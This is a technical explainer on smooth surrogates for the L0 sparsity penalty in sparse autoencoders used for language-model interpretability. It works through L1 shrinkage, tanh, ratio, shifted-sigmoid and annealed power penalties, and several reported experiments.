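# Differentiable surrogates for the L0 sparsity penalty in sparse autoencoders

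## Why can a sparse autoencoder not be trained directly on the number of active features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the activations of a larger model as weighted sums of learned directions, using only a few directions for each input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what computations a trained network carries out, apply SAEs mainly to language models. Each layer of a language model produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). The individual coordinates of that vector, called neurons, seldom have one clear meaning. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

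A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm when few concepts occur at once. An SAE tries to undo it by using more hidden units, or features, than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on activations of 512 neurons. With so many features, many combinations would reproduce the same activation, and requiring that only a few be active narrows the choice. The intuition, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, is that a single sentence often contains very few concepts, even though a whole dataset may span many.

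Peng and colleagues report that SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting or steering concepts chosen in advance in two large evaluations, and that Google DeepMind's interpretability team then lowered the priority of SAE research. They argue that SAEs remain strong tools for finding concepts that nobody specified beforehand. For that use, a person or another language model must be able to examine the active features one by one, so the number of active features directly matters.

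### The network and its loss

An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the encoder turns an activation $x$ into one number per feature, the pre-activation $\pi$, and then applies an activation function. In the basic design this function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The result is the code $f$, which the decoder turns back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original activation:

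$$\pi = W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Each feature $i$ therefore has a row in the encoder matrix, which determines when the feature activates, and a column $d_i$ in the decoder matrix, the direction that it adds to the reconstruction. Its entry $f_i$ in the code sets how much of that direction to add. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to lower a loss with two parts:

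$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

The squared error penalizes poor reconstruction, $S$ is some measure of how far the code is from sparse, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives the same general form and cautions that a low loss indicates good reconstruction and sparsity but does not show whether the features match the structure of the model.

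### A count without a slope

The obvious choice for $S$ is the number of active features, written L0. It is a sum of Heaviside steps, where $H(z)$ is 1 for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\|f\|_0 = \sum_i H(f_i) = \sum_i H(\pi_i)$$

The two sums agree because the ReLU gives a positive output exactly when the pre-activation is positive.

Gradient descent computes how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. If a feature's pre-activation falls from 0.3 to 0.29, or even to 0.01, the feature still adds 1 to the count, which drops only when the pre-activation reaches zero. The derivative of the step function $H$ is therefore zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump itself, so the gradient of the whole loss equals the gradient of the reconstruction error, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

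Searching over sets of features instead of following a gradient is also impractical. With 4,096 features there are more than $10^{29}$ ways to choose ten, and the choice must be made again for every token. Bricken and colleagues point out that exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They also did not want an exact solver, because a network cannot be solving an NP-hard problem inside a single layer, so a very strong search might recover features that the model itself cannot access. A ReLU encoder resembles a layer of the language model and should have roughly similar computational power.

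### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The first SAEs for language models replaced the count with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the feature activations. Bricken and colleagues used this penalty, as did *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). Since a ReLU code has no negative entries, the penalty is $\lambda\sum_i f_i$. Its slope for each active feature is $\lambda$, however small the activation, so L1 can push weak features all the way to exactly zero.

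The drawback of L1 is easiest to see with a single feature. Let $a > 0$ be the feature's true strength on some input, let the decoder direction be fixed at unit length, and let the encoder output any activation $f \ge 0$.

With the L0 penalty, the loss is $(a-f)^2$, plus $\lambda$ if $f$ is not zero. Every nonzero $f$ adds the same $\lambda$, so the best nonzero value is $f = a$, which gives a loss of $\lambda$. Switching the feature off gives a loss of $a^2$. The optimal value is therefore $f = a$ if $a^2$ exceeds $\lambda$, and $f = 0$ otherwise.

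With the L1 penalty, the loss is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$. Setting its derivative, $-2(a-f) + \lambda$, to zero gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, or $f = 0$ if $a - \lambda/2$ is negative.

Take $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. The L0 penalty gives an activation of 1, and the L1 penalty gives 0.9. The L1 answer is too low by 0.1, but its L1 loss is $0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19$, which is less than the 0.2 for the correct value. This systematic underestimation is called shrinkage, though some researchers call it feature suppression. The bias grows with $\lambda$. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) illustrate it in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* with $\lambda = 1$, which gives an activation of one half.

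The two penalties also differ in which features they remove. At $\lambda = 0.2$, L0 removes all features weaker than $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.447$, while L1 removes only those weaker than 0.1. Making L1 remove the same features would require raising its coefficient to about 0.894, and every surviving feature would then shrink by 0.447.

| True strength $a$ | L0, λ = 0.2 | L1, λ = 0.2 | L1, λ = 0.894 |
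|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.553 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.553 |

With L1, a single coefficient controls both which features are selected and the error in their activation sizes, so stricter selection increases that error.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same constant subtraction and tested for it in Pythia-70m, a small open language model. In five of the model's six layers, the SAE's reconstructions averaged 84% to 89% of the length of the original activations; in the last layer, they averaged over 99%. Retraining the decoder without a sparsity penalty, with the encoder frozen, raised the figure in those five layers to between 92% and 98%. It also cut the squared error by about 9% and closed about 24% of the gap in perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Wright and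 Sharkey attributed the remaining shortfall in length to features missing from the encoder and other errors that a decoder cannot repair. Retraining the encoder without the penalty made far more features active, so dropping the penalty late in training does not solve the problem.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, isolates the effect more cleanly by training SAEs on a toy model with 32 known features in 8 dimensions. He then froze the set of active features and refitted only their magnitudes. In the L1 SAE, the magnitudes rose by 22.5% and the refit recovered 91.2% of the reconstruction gap. In an SAE that keeps its largest activations and has no penalty, the magnitudes moved by 0.05%. Most of the L1 SAE's excess error in this toy model therefore came from wrong magnitudes, and little from a wrong choice of features. The much smaller gain in Pythia suggests that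 this does not carry over in full to real activations, although the two percentages measure different things. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues caution that L1 also influences which encoder and decoder directions the SAE learns, and that rescaling the activations afterwards does not change those directions.

L1 has a further weakness that L0 lacks. Halving every activation and doubling every decoder column halves the L1 penalty but leaves the reconstruction and the set of active features unchanged. Repeating this brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without making the code any sparser. The result is a simple case of a degenerate solution, a setting of the parameters that scores well on the training loss without giving a useful sparse code. Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder column. A later variant multiplies each activation in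 the penalty by the length of its decoder column, so that rescaling leaves the penalty unchanged.

### How researchers score an SAE

Evaluation doesn't require a gradient, so researchers can count active features directly, whatever surrogate they used in training. They report the mean L0, the average number of active features per token. It equals the sum, over all features, of the fraction of tokens on which each feature is active, so a mean L0 of 50 can come from many rarely active features or from fewer features that are active very often.

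A standard measure of reconstruction error is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the SAE's mean squared error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than the average. It treats errors of equal size alike, although some affect the language model far more than others. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues therefore use as their primary measure the rise in the model's cross-entropy loss (its error in predicting the next token) when they splice in the SAE so that later layers receive $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$.

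Some papers convert this rise into a percentage, the "loss recovered", on a scale where 100% means no damage and 0% means the damage done by replacing the activation with zeros. Replacing a whole activation with zeros does so much harm that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this scale. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 and obtained 98.2%. With that SAE spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

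These averages don't show how activity is distributed across features, so researchers also count the features at the extremes. A dead feature never or almost never activates. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues count a feature as dead if it activates on fewer than one token in ten million. Dead features add nothing to L0 and waste capacity. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead when they took no countermeasures, and 7% in their largest SAE when they did.

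Dense features are the opposite extreme, and are commonly defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. In the 131,000-feature SAEs of *Jumping Ahead*, they made up less than 0.06% of the total, or fewer than about 78 features. Even so, 78 such features would add at least 7.8 to the mean L0, which was below 100 in all these SAEs. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues found dense features less interpretable on the whole, but not all of them are faults. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identifies a group that promotes or suppresses next tokens beginning with a particular letter, and this group accounts for 20% of the dense features in the layer where it appears. A high count of dense features is therefore a reason to examine them, but does not by itself show that training failed.

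Comparing designs is of little use unless they have the same mean L0, because sparsity trades off against reconstruction quality. Researchers usually train each design at several values of $\lambda$ and plot reconstruction quality against L0. A design with a better curve is not necessarily a better SAE. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its features densely over the whole space, but would reveal no structure. Less extreme examples occur in practice. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite, found that Matryoshka SAEs, which organise their features in a hierarchy, separated concepts far better than other designs but reconstructed slightly worse.

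### Where a smooth function can enter

Replacing the step with something smooth restores a usable gradient, and the consequences depend on where the replacement goes.

A differentiable surrogate can replace the count in the penalty alone. The ReLU still produces the code, inactive features are still exactly zero, and only the term multiplied by $\lambda$ changes. L1 is a surrogate of this kind, as are penalties such as tanh, which level off for strong activations and so come closer to a count. The decoder still receives a sparse code, but the training loss no longer contains the number of active features, so the penalty can fall while that number stays the same, as in the rescaling loophole.

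The code can also include a soft gate, such as a sigmoid that rises gradually from 0 to 1, which multiplies each feature's magnitude before decoding. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so features that a hard gate would switch off still add a little to the reconstruction. This leakage changes what the decoder learns to rely on. It also makes L0 ambiguous, because with no exact zeros the count depends on a chosen cutoff.

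The approximation can instead be used only in the backward pass, the stage of training that computes gradients. The code and the count then stay exact, and a made-up derivative, called a straight-through estimator, replaces the derivative of the step in a narrow window around the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* trains JumpReLU SAEs this way. The method is justified because training aims to minimize the average loss over many activations. On a single token the count jumps as a threshold moves, but the average count over a large dataset changes gradually, so it has a slope that can be estimated.

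Some designs use more than one of these places. For example, a sigmoid gate can scale the code, and the sum of its values over features can serve as the penalty. The small gate values that affect the reconstruction then also add to the penalty.

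## Which smooth penalties have been tried, and what did they produce?

The smallest fix changes only the penalty. The ReLU code keeps its exact zeros, and the sparsity term becomes a sum $S(f) = \sum_i s(f_i)$, where $s$ is a curve that flattens out for large activations. In 2024 researchers tried four such curves on SAEs: a hyperbolic tangent, a simple ratio, a sigmoid shifted to the right, and powers of the activation below one. The experiments are early and mostly small, but they revealed problems that researchers tried to fix in later designs.

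### Four curves and their slopes

Gradient descent depends only on the slope of a penalty, not its value. The slope near zero determines how hard training pushes a weak feature to switch off, and the slope at large activations determines how much it shrinks a strong feature. L1 has a slope of 1 everywhere, so it can't switch off weak features without also shrinking strong ones. The other penalties separate the two effects to different degrees.

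The tanh penalty is $s(f) = \tanh(cf)$, where $c$ controls how soon the curve levels off at 1. Its slope is $c/\cosh^2(cf)$, which decays exponentially as $f$ grows. The ratio penalty is $s(f) = f/(f+\varepsilon)$. It reaches one half at $f = \varepsilon$ and approaches 1 slowly, with slope $\varepsilon/(f+\varepsilon)^2$. The power penalty is $s(f) = f^p$ with $p$ between 0 and 1, and its slope is $p f^{p-1}$. It never levels off completely, but it gets closer to a step as $p$ approaches 0.

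The shifted sigmoid needs two settings, a small starting value $\eta$ and a width $\delta$:

$$s(f) = \sigma\!\left(m\left(f - \tfrac{\delta}{2}\right)\right), \qquad m = \frac{2}{\delta}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta} - 1\right)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid. The formula for $m$ makes the curve pass through $\eta$ at $f = 0$ and through $1 - \eta$ at $f = \delta$, so $\delta$ is the distance over which the penalty rises from almost 0 to almost 1. The curve's slope is $m\,s(1-s)$.

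| Penalty on one feature | Value at $f=0$ | Slope at $f=0$ | Slope at $f=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, $f$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\tanh(4f)$ | 0 | 4 | 0.005 |
| $f/(f+0.2)$ | 0 | 5 | 0.14 |
| $f^{0.5}$ | 0 | infinite | 0.5 |
| $f^{0.2}$ | 0 | infinite | 0.2 |
| Shifted sigmoid, $\eta=0.01$, $\delta=1$ | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Shifted sigmoid, $\eta=0.01$, $\delta=10$ | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.022 |

Every curve except the power has a setting that must match the scale of the activations. For example, if a feature's typical activations are around 10, $\tanh(4f)$ is flat over nearly its whole working range, and a $c$ smaller than 4 would suit it better. With a power, a change of scale only multiplies the penalty by a constant, which $\lambda$ can absorb.

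Unlike the other penalties, the shifted sigmoid is steepest in the middle, at $f = \delta/2$, and flattest at the two ends, so it barely pushes a weakly active feature towards zero. It also penalizes several weak activations together less than one strong activation.

The shifted sigmoid's nonzero value at $f = 0$ is harmless, because an inactive feature adds a constant 0.01 to the penalty and constants don't affect the gradient. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025), which is outside SAE research, describes a more extreme case. Its penalty on model parameters is $\sigma(\beta|x|)$ with $\beta = 5$ and no shift, so every parameter that is exactly zero contributes 0.5. The paper notes that this is not a direct approximation of the count. It still works as a sparsity penalty. Because $\sigma(z) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh(z/2)$, it equals half of $\tanh(2.5|x|)$ plus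 a constant, so training with it amounts to training with a tanh penalty at half the coefficient. Shifting a sigmoid to the right brings its value at zero close to the true count, but removes the steep slope at zero that pushes weak features to zero.

### The one-feature problem again

The single-feature example from the discussion of L1 shows what these slopes do. A feature has true strength $a$, and the encoder may output any $f \ge 0$. The loss is now $(a-f)^2 + \lambda s(f)$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

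$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,s'(f)$$

Shrinkage equals half the coefficient $\lambda$ times the slope of the penalty at the solution. The slope of L1 is always 1, so it subtracts a constant $\lambda/2$. With $\tanh(4f)$ and $a = 1$, the slope is about 0.005 and the shrinkage nearly vanishes.

Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives only candidate solutions, so each candidate must also have a lower loss than $a^2 + \lambda s(0)$, the loss with the feature off. The table gives the best activation for four true strengths at $\lambda = 0.2$ and the weakest feature each penalty keeps.

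| Penalty, λ = 0.2 | $a=0.05$ | $a=0.3$ | $a=1$ | $a=3$ | Weakest strength kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.447 |
| L1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| $\tanh(4f)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.9995 | 3.000 | 0.40 |
| $f/(f+0.2)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.986 | 2.998 | 0.347 |
| $f^{0.5}$ | 0 | 0 | 0.949 | 2.971 | 0.323 |
| $f^{0.2}$ | 0 | 0 | 0.980 | 2.992 | 0.406 |
| Shifted sigmoid, δ = 1 | 0.037 | 0.233 | 0.990 | 3.000 | 0.009 |

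Tanh, the ratio and the powers all come close to L0, removing nearly the same weak features and barely changing the strong ones. The shifted sigmoid also barely changes strong features, but it keeps a feature of strength 0.05 that every other penalty removes.

With the ratio penalty, switching the feature on lowers the loss when $2a > f + \lambda/(f+\varepsilon)$ for some positive $f$. If $\varepsilon < \sqrt{\lambda}$, the right-hand side is smallest at $f = \sqrt{\lambda} - \varepsilon$, so the feature stays on when $a$ exceeds a cutoff of $\sqrt{\lambda} - \varepsilon/2$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this cutoff approaches $\sqrt{\lambda}$, the exact L0 cutoff.

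The same calculation shows that the optimal activation jumps from zero to $\sqrt{0.2} - 0.2 \approx 0.247$ at the cutoff, and no value of $a$ makes a smaller nonzero activation optimal. L1 has no such gap, because its activations grow continuously from zero. Power penalties behave like the ratio penalty. *Automatic Rank Allocation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies them to a different problem, describes how they set small inputs exactly to zero and keep large ones nonzero. Trained networks can show the gap too. On images of handwritten digits, *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) compares an L1 penalty with a logarithmic one, which also flattens for large values. The histogram of hidden values separates active from inactive units clearly with the logarithmic penalty but not with L1.

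Penalties that produce the jump also give the loss more than one minimum. For the ratio penalty at these settings, $f = 0$ is a local minimum whenever $a$ is below 0.5. A feature of strength 0.45 would give a lower loss switched on, but gradient descent that starts near zero leaves it off. A power penalty with an exponent below one has infinite slope at zero, so zero is a local minimum however strong the feature is. L1 doesn't have this problem in the one-feature case, because its loss is convex and has a single minimum.

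### Anthropic's tanh experiment

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic suspected shrinkage of a practical cost: their L1 SAEs recovered less of the language model's loss than they had hoped. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a February collection of informal research notes, Adam Jermyn and three colleagues describe SAEs that they trained with the penalty

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf)$$

Near zero, the penalty has slope $A$, the same as an L1 penalty with coefficient $A$, so it pushes weakly active features towards zero as L1 does. For strongly active features, the penalty levels off at $A/B$ and barely shrinks their activations. In the notation used above, $\lambda = A/B$ and $c = B$.

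On the standard measures, L0 and loss recovered, the tanh SAEs gave a better trade-off than the L1 SAEs, often by a wide margin, but their features were much harder to interpret. Jermyn and his colleagues attributed this to how often the features were active. The tanh SAEs had many more features that were active on a large share of tokens, and their most frequent features were active on more than 10% of tokens, considerably more often than those of the L1 SAEs.

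An SAE's L0 can improve even if some features become denser, as long as lower activity in its other features more than offsets the increase. A plot of L0 against loss recovered can't show this shift.

The team varied both $A$ and $B$ over a wide range and tried several small changes to the architecture. None of this fixed the problem, and they put the approach aside. They tentatively suggested that L1 works partly because it also penalizes features on the examples where they are strongly active. A feature that is on for a fifth of all tokens comes under a lot of pressure with L1 and very little with tanh.

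They also found that raising the tanh coefficient did not eliminate the dense features. This is evidence against the simplest version of that theory, in which only the total pressure towards lower activations matters, because a large enough coefficient should then eliminate them.

The one-feature problem suggests why a larger coefficient might fail, though Anthropic did not test this explanation. With $a = 1$ and the $\tanh(4f)$ penalty, raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 2 makes it better to switch the feature off, since the loss is then 1 with the feature off and about 2 with it on. But at $f = 1$ the penalty's slope, multiplied by $\lambda$, is still only about 0.01, so gradient descent settles at $f \approx 0.994$ and the feature stays on, at about twice the achievable loss. In a real SAE, the pre-activations vary from token to token, and a feature's weak activations can lower its bias, so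 this example shows only that the simple theory's prediction need not hold.

The 10% mark is the only figure Anthropic gave for these results, and it published no plots. It asked readers to treat the notes like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Anthropic also described the features as hard to interpret before other research found real information in some dense features. Tanh penalties returned in 2025, combined with learned thresholds.

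### A ratio penalty on GPT-2 small

Farrell's *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders* (2024) followed soon after Anthropic's note and gives more detail. Farrell trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, an open language model from OpenAI, using the residual stream at layer 1. The residual stream is the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. He compared his SAEs with one that Joseph Bloom had already trained on the same activations with an L1 penalty and "ghost gradients", an artificial training signal for dead features. Farrell used the same learning rate, number of features (24,576), batch size and number of training steps as Bloom. He removed the bias that Bloom's SAE applies before its encoder, and checked that removing it from the L1 setup made little difference by itself.

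His loss has three terms:

$$L = \text{MSE} + \lambda_0\sum_i \frac{f_i}{f_i+\varepsilon} + \lambda_{min}\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\log_{10}s_{min} - \log_{10}s_i\big)$$

MSE is the mean squared reconstruction error, and the second term is the ratio penalty, averaged over the batch, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The third term discourages dead features. It uses $s_i$, an estimate of how often feature $i$ activates, which Farrell computes by averaging $f_i/(f_i+\varepsilon)$ over tokens. The term is zero for features with $s_i$ above $s_{min} = 10^{-5}$ and grows as $s_i$ falls below that. Its coefficient $\lambda_{min}$ is $10^{-6}$.

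A batch of 4,096 tokens is far too small to measure a frequency of one in 100,000, so Farrell averaged each feature's frequency over many recent steps to decide whether the term applies. The gradient still came from the current batch alone.

He trained five SAEs that differ only in $\lambda_0$:

| SAE | Mean L0 | Squared error | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 reference | 14.60 | 0.00110 | 3,777 |
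| $\lambda_0 = 3\times10^{-5}$ | 19.34 | 0.00070 | 79 |
| $\lambda_0 = 3.5\times10^{-5}$ | 16.94 | 0.00074 | 86 |
| $\lambda_0 = 5\times10^{-5}$ | 13.76 | 0.00078 | 94 |
| $\lambda_0 = 7\times10^{-5}$ | 10.95 | 0.00087 | 161 |
| $\lambda_0 = 9\times10^{-5}$ | 9.27 | 0.00093 | 218 |

The last three SAEs have both lower L0 and lower error than the reference. The one with $\lambda_0 = 5\times10^{-5}$ has a 6% lower L0 and about 30% lower error, and the sparsest has a 37% lower L0 and about 15% lower error. About 15% of the reference SAE's features are dead, compared with less than 1% in each new SAE. Farrell found similar improvements at layers 2 and 9.

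These runs use both the ratio penalty and an added term against rare features, so the table can't show which change helped. When a reader raised this under the post, Farrell briefly described the results of separate runs, without exact figures. With the ratio penalty alone, half or more of the features died and the error was a few times higher, much as with a plain L1 penalty. With the added term and an L1 penalty, the error was similar to that of his main SAEs, but L0 was about twice as high. On this evidence, the ratio penalty roughly halves the number of active features at a given error, but only if something else prevents features from dying. The reference SAE used ghost gradients for this, which may be why only 15% of its features died.

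Farrell's SAEs had much higher L1 norms than the reference SAE, although all of them fix the length of the decoder columns. Weaker shrinkage would raise the L1 norm, but Farrell treats the higher norms only as evidence that the SAEs differ.

Farrell also saw a milder form of the density problem. The SAE with $\lambda_0 = 7\times10^{-5}$ had seven features that were active on more than 20% of tokens and absent from the L1 reference. The same or very similar features appeared in all five SAEs. In his reply to the reader, he listed nine features active on more than 10% of tokens. One was active on 99.2% of tokens, everywhere except on the special token that opens a text. Three, at 63%, 37% and 34%, tracked the position of the token in the text. Others were active after articles, after commas, near the start of sentences or on nouns, and one had no clear meaning. Farrell thought some of them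 probably mixed several meanings.

The frequencies of those nine features add up to about 3.1. The five SAEs have mean L0 values between 9.27 and 19.34, so nine features out of 24,576 would account for between a sixth and a third of all activations. That is a large share for features that are on almost regardless of content, though most of them had a recognizable meaning.

Farrell also tried a tanh penalty. It worked reasonably well but gave a worse combination of L0 and error than the ratio. Contrary to Anthropic's result, it did not produce dense features. The two experiments used different models and activations, and Farrell used $\tanh(f)$ without a scale factor. Its slope at $f = 1$ is 0.42, so it still pushes down activations that $\tanh(4f)$ would barely affect. If most activations in his SAEs were 1 or smaller, his penalty behaved partly like L1. That would fit Anthropic's theory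 about pressure on strong activations, but Anthropic varied the scale factor widely and found no setting that helped, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

A smaller $\varepsilon$ brings the penalty closer to a true count but concentrates the gradient on very small activations, leaving little for larger ones. Farrell tested 0.05 and found a very small improvement in error that took more training to reach. He suggested starting with a larger $\varepsilon$ and lowering it during training, but left open whether this is necessary. L0 and the error were both still falling when his runs ended after about 300 million tokens, whereas the reference SAE had levelled off.

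It is less clear whether the SAEs are more useful. Farrell looked at random features and found them interpretable, but did not compare them systematically with L1 features. He did compare feature directions. In one of his SAEs, 10% of the features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with some feature of the L1 reference, and half had a similarity above 0.686. Two of his own SAEs resembled each other about as much. Another reader pointed out that, without a comparison between two L1 SAEs, these figures aren't enough to determine whether the two penalties find the same features.

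### A shifted sigmoid on OthelloGPT

OthelloGPT, a small language model trained to predict legal Othello moves from lists of moves, makes it possible to check features against known facts. Earlier researchers had shown that its activations encode the state of the board, so an SAE that finds the model's real features should contain some that indicate, for example, that a particular square is empty.

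Andrew Quaisley used this test in a 2024 research report on alternative sparsity methods. He trained SAEs on the residual stream after layer 3, with four passes over 100,000 games. He then counted how many of the 180 combinations of board position and state (empty, own piece or enemy piece) had at least one feature that classified them with an AUROC above 0.9. The AUROC is the probability that the feature is more active on a random board where the state holds than on one where it doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

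His "smoothed L0" penalty is the shifted sigmoid given earlier, averaged over all features. In every run, he set the sigmoid's value to $\eta = 0.01$ when the activation is zero, and he varied the width $\delta$ and the sparsity coefficient. The best SAE used $\delta = 10$ and a coefficient of 0.7. It left 7.9% of the variance unexplained and contained 38 good classifiers, compared with 29 for an L1 penalty and one for an SAE with no sparsity penalty.

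On average, 32.6% of that SAE's feature activations were greater than 1.0. L0 counts smaller nonzero activations too, so at least that share of the features was active on a typical input, which is not sparse in any ordinary sense. This is unsurprising given the formula. With $\delta = 10$, an inactive feature contributes 0.01 to the sum and a feature with activation 1 contributes about 0.025, so switching it off lowers the sum by only about 0.015. The penalty reaches one half only at an activation of 5. It therefore did little to push features to zero when their activations were in the low, flat part of the curve.

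Quaisley does not report the L1 SAE's sparsity, so the scores of 38 and 29 may come from SAEs with very different L0s. A higher L0 could directly raise the score, because a feature that responds weakly on many boards can still rank them well enough to pass the AUROC threshold.

He described the project as a search for methods that deserve further study, not as strong evidence for replacing L1. He lacked the resources for a large sweep of settings, so for each method he guessed plausible values and trained a batch of typically 8 to 16 SAEs. He discarded the weaker ones based on sparsity and unexplained variance, and counted classifiers only for the rest because counting took a lot of compute. He then trained another batch near the best settings. For L1 he used a single coefficient, 0.077, from an earlier researcher's sweep. He also called the AUROC threshold somewhat arbitrary.

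Two other penalties in the same project did no better than L1. One compared the square of the summed activations with the sum of their squares and gave 21 good classifiers. The other penalized everything outside the $k$ largest activations and gave 28. The highest number, 45, came from changing the activations directly, by keeping the 70 largest and scaling down the rest without removing them.

### Annealed powers

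Powers below one have the steepest slope at zero of all these penalties, and the local minima that come with it. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, dealt with this by changing the power during training, a method they call p-annealing. The penalty at training step $t$ is

$$\lambda_t\sum_i f_i^{\,p_t}$$

Training begins with $p = 1$, which is ordinary L1. After 10,000 steps, $p$ starts to fall linearly, and it reaches 0.2 at the end. In early trials that used a low $p$ from the start, training tended to get stuck in poor solutions. Annealing $p$ first finds a reasonable solution with the easier L1 penalty, then gradually moves the penalty closer to a count of nonzero activations.

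Lowering $p$ also changes the size of the penalty. For an activation of 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 at $p = 1$ and about 0.4 at $p = 0.2$, which is 40 times as much. With a fixed $\lambda$, a coefficient suited to the end of training would be far too weak at the start, and Karvonen and colleagues found the result worse than training with a constant $p$. They therefore rescale the coefficient whenever $p$ changes:

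$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t\,\frac{\sum f_i^{\,p_t}}{\sum f_i^{\,p_{t+1}}}$$

Both sums run over all features in a store of recent batches, so the total penalty stays the same at the moment of the change. If every activation grows by 1%, a penalty with power $p$ grows by about $p$ per cent, so at a fixed total, the pressure to shrink the whole code at $p = 0.2$ is one fifth of the pressure at $p = 1$. But the penalty at $p = 0.2$ pushes very weak activations towards zero much more strongly.

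Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 SAEs on each of two small language models, one for chess and one for Othello, with 4,096 or 8,192 features. They measured "coverage" by finding the single feature that best detected each property of the board, such as a knight on a given square, and averaging those features' scores. The annealed SAEs consistently beat those with a constant L1 penalty on coverage and on the usual measures of sparsity and loss recovered. Their coverage was comparable to that of Gated SAEs, which compute whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is and need 50% more computation per pass. The Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss in some cases.

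Annealing also reduced shrinkage about as much as the gated design did. Karvonen and colleagues measured shrinkage by the factor $\gamma$ by which one would have to divide the reconstructions to best fit the original activations, so 1 means no bias. $\gamma$ was about 0.98 for chess but about 0.80 for Othello, which is still a considerable bias. Even the best chess SAE scored only 0.48 on coverage of the features the researchers had in mind, compared with 0.98 for supervised linear classifiers, so a better penalty closed only part of the gap.

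Annealing changes only the loss, so a finished SAE is an ordinary ReLU SAE and needs no special code to run. This probably helped the method outlast the others, and it was still among the seven designs that *SAEBench* trained and compared in 2025. The Matryoshka SAE did best overall in that comparison, with the top scores on five of the eight metrics at typical sparsity levels.

More recent tests point to dead features, the same weakness that Farrell met with his ratio penalty. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 features on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. With p-annealing alone, about 27% of the features were dead, compared with about 20% in ordinary ReLU SAEs of the same size, so annealing did not help and may have made things slightly worse. One reason follows from the formulas. A steep slope at zero suppresses rarely used features as well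 as noise, and once the ReLU outputs zero on every token, no gradient reaches the feature to bring it back.

To reduce dead features without changing the penalty, Brzozowski and Chung constrained each feature's encoder row and decoder column to have an inner product of 1. This keeps the direction a feature detects tied to the direction it writes. Combined with p-annealing, the constraint reduced dead features to nearly zero at all sparsity levels and explained more variance at most of them. Annealing alone had slightly higher loss recovered, but only at the highest sparsity levels.

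## Why does a sigmoid gate leave inactive features partly on, and what does that distort?

The smooth penalties tried in 2024 left the code alone, so a feature with a negative pre-activation still reached the decoder as an exact zero. A sigmoid gate changes the code as well. Each feature gets a threshold $\theta_i$, and a temperature $T$, shared by all features, sets how gradually the gate opens:

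$$g_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_i - \theta_i}{T}\right), \qquad f_i = m_i\,g_i, \qquad S = \sum_i g_i$$

The magnitude $m_i$ can be $\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i)$. The gate equals one half at the threshold and approaches 1 above it and 0 below it. As $T$ shrinks, the gate approaches a hard gate and $S$ approaches L0. The gate both scales the code and supplies the count, and its slope is nonzero everywhere.

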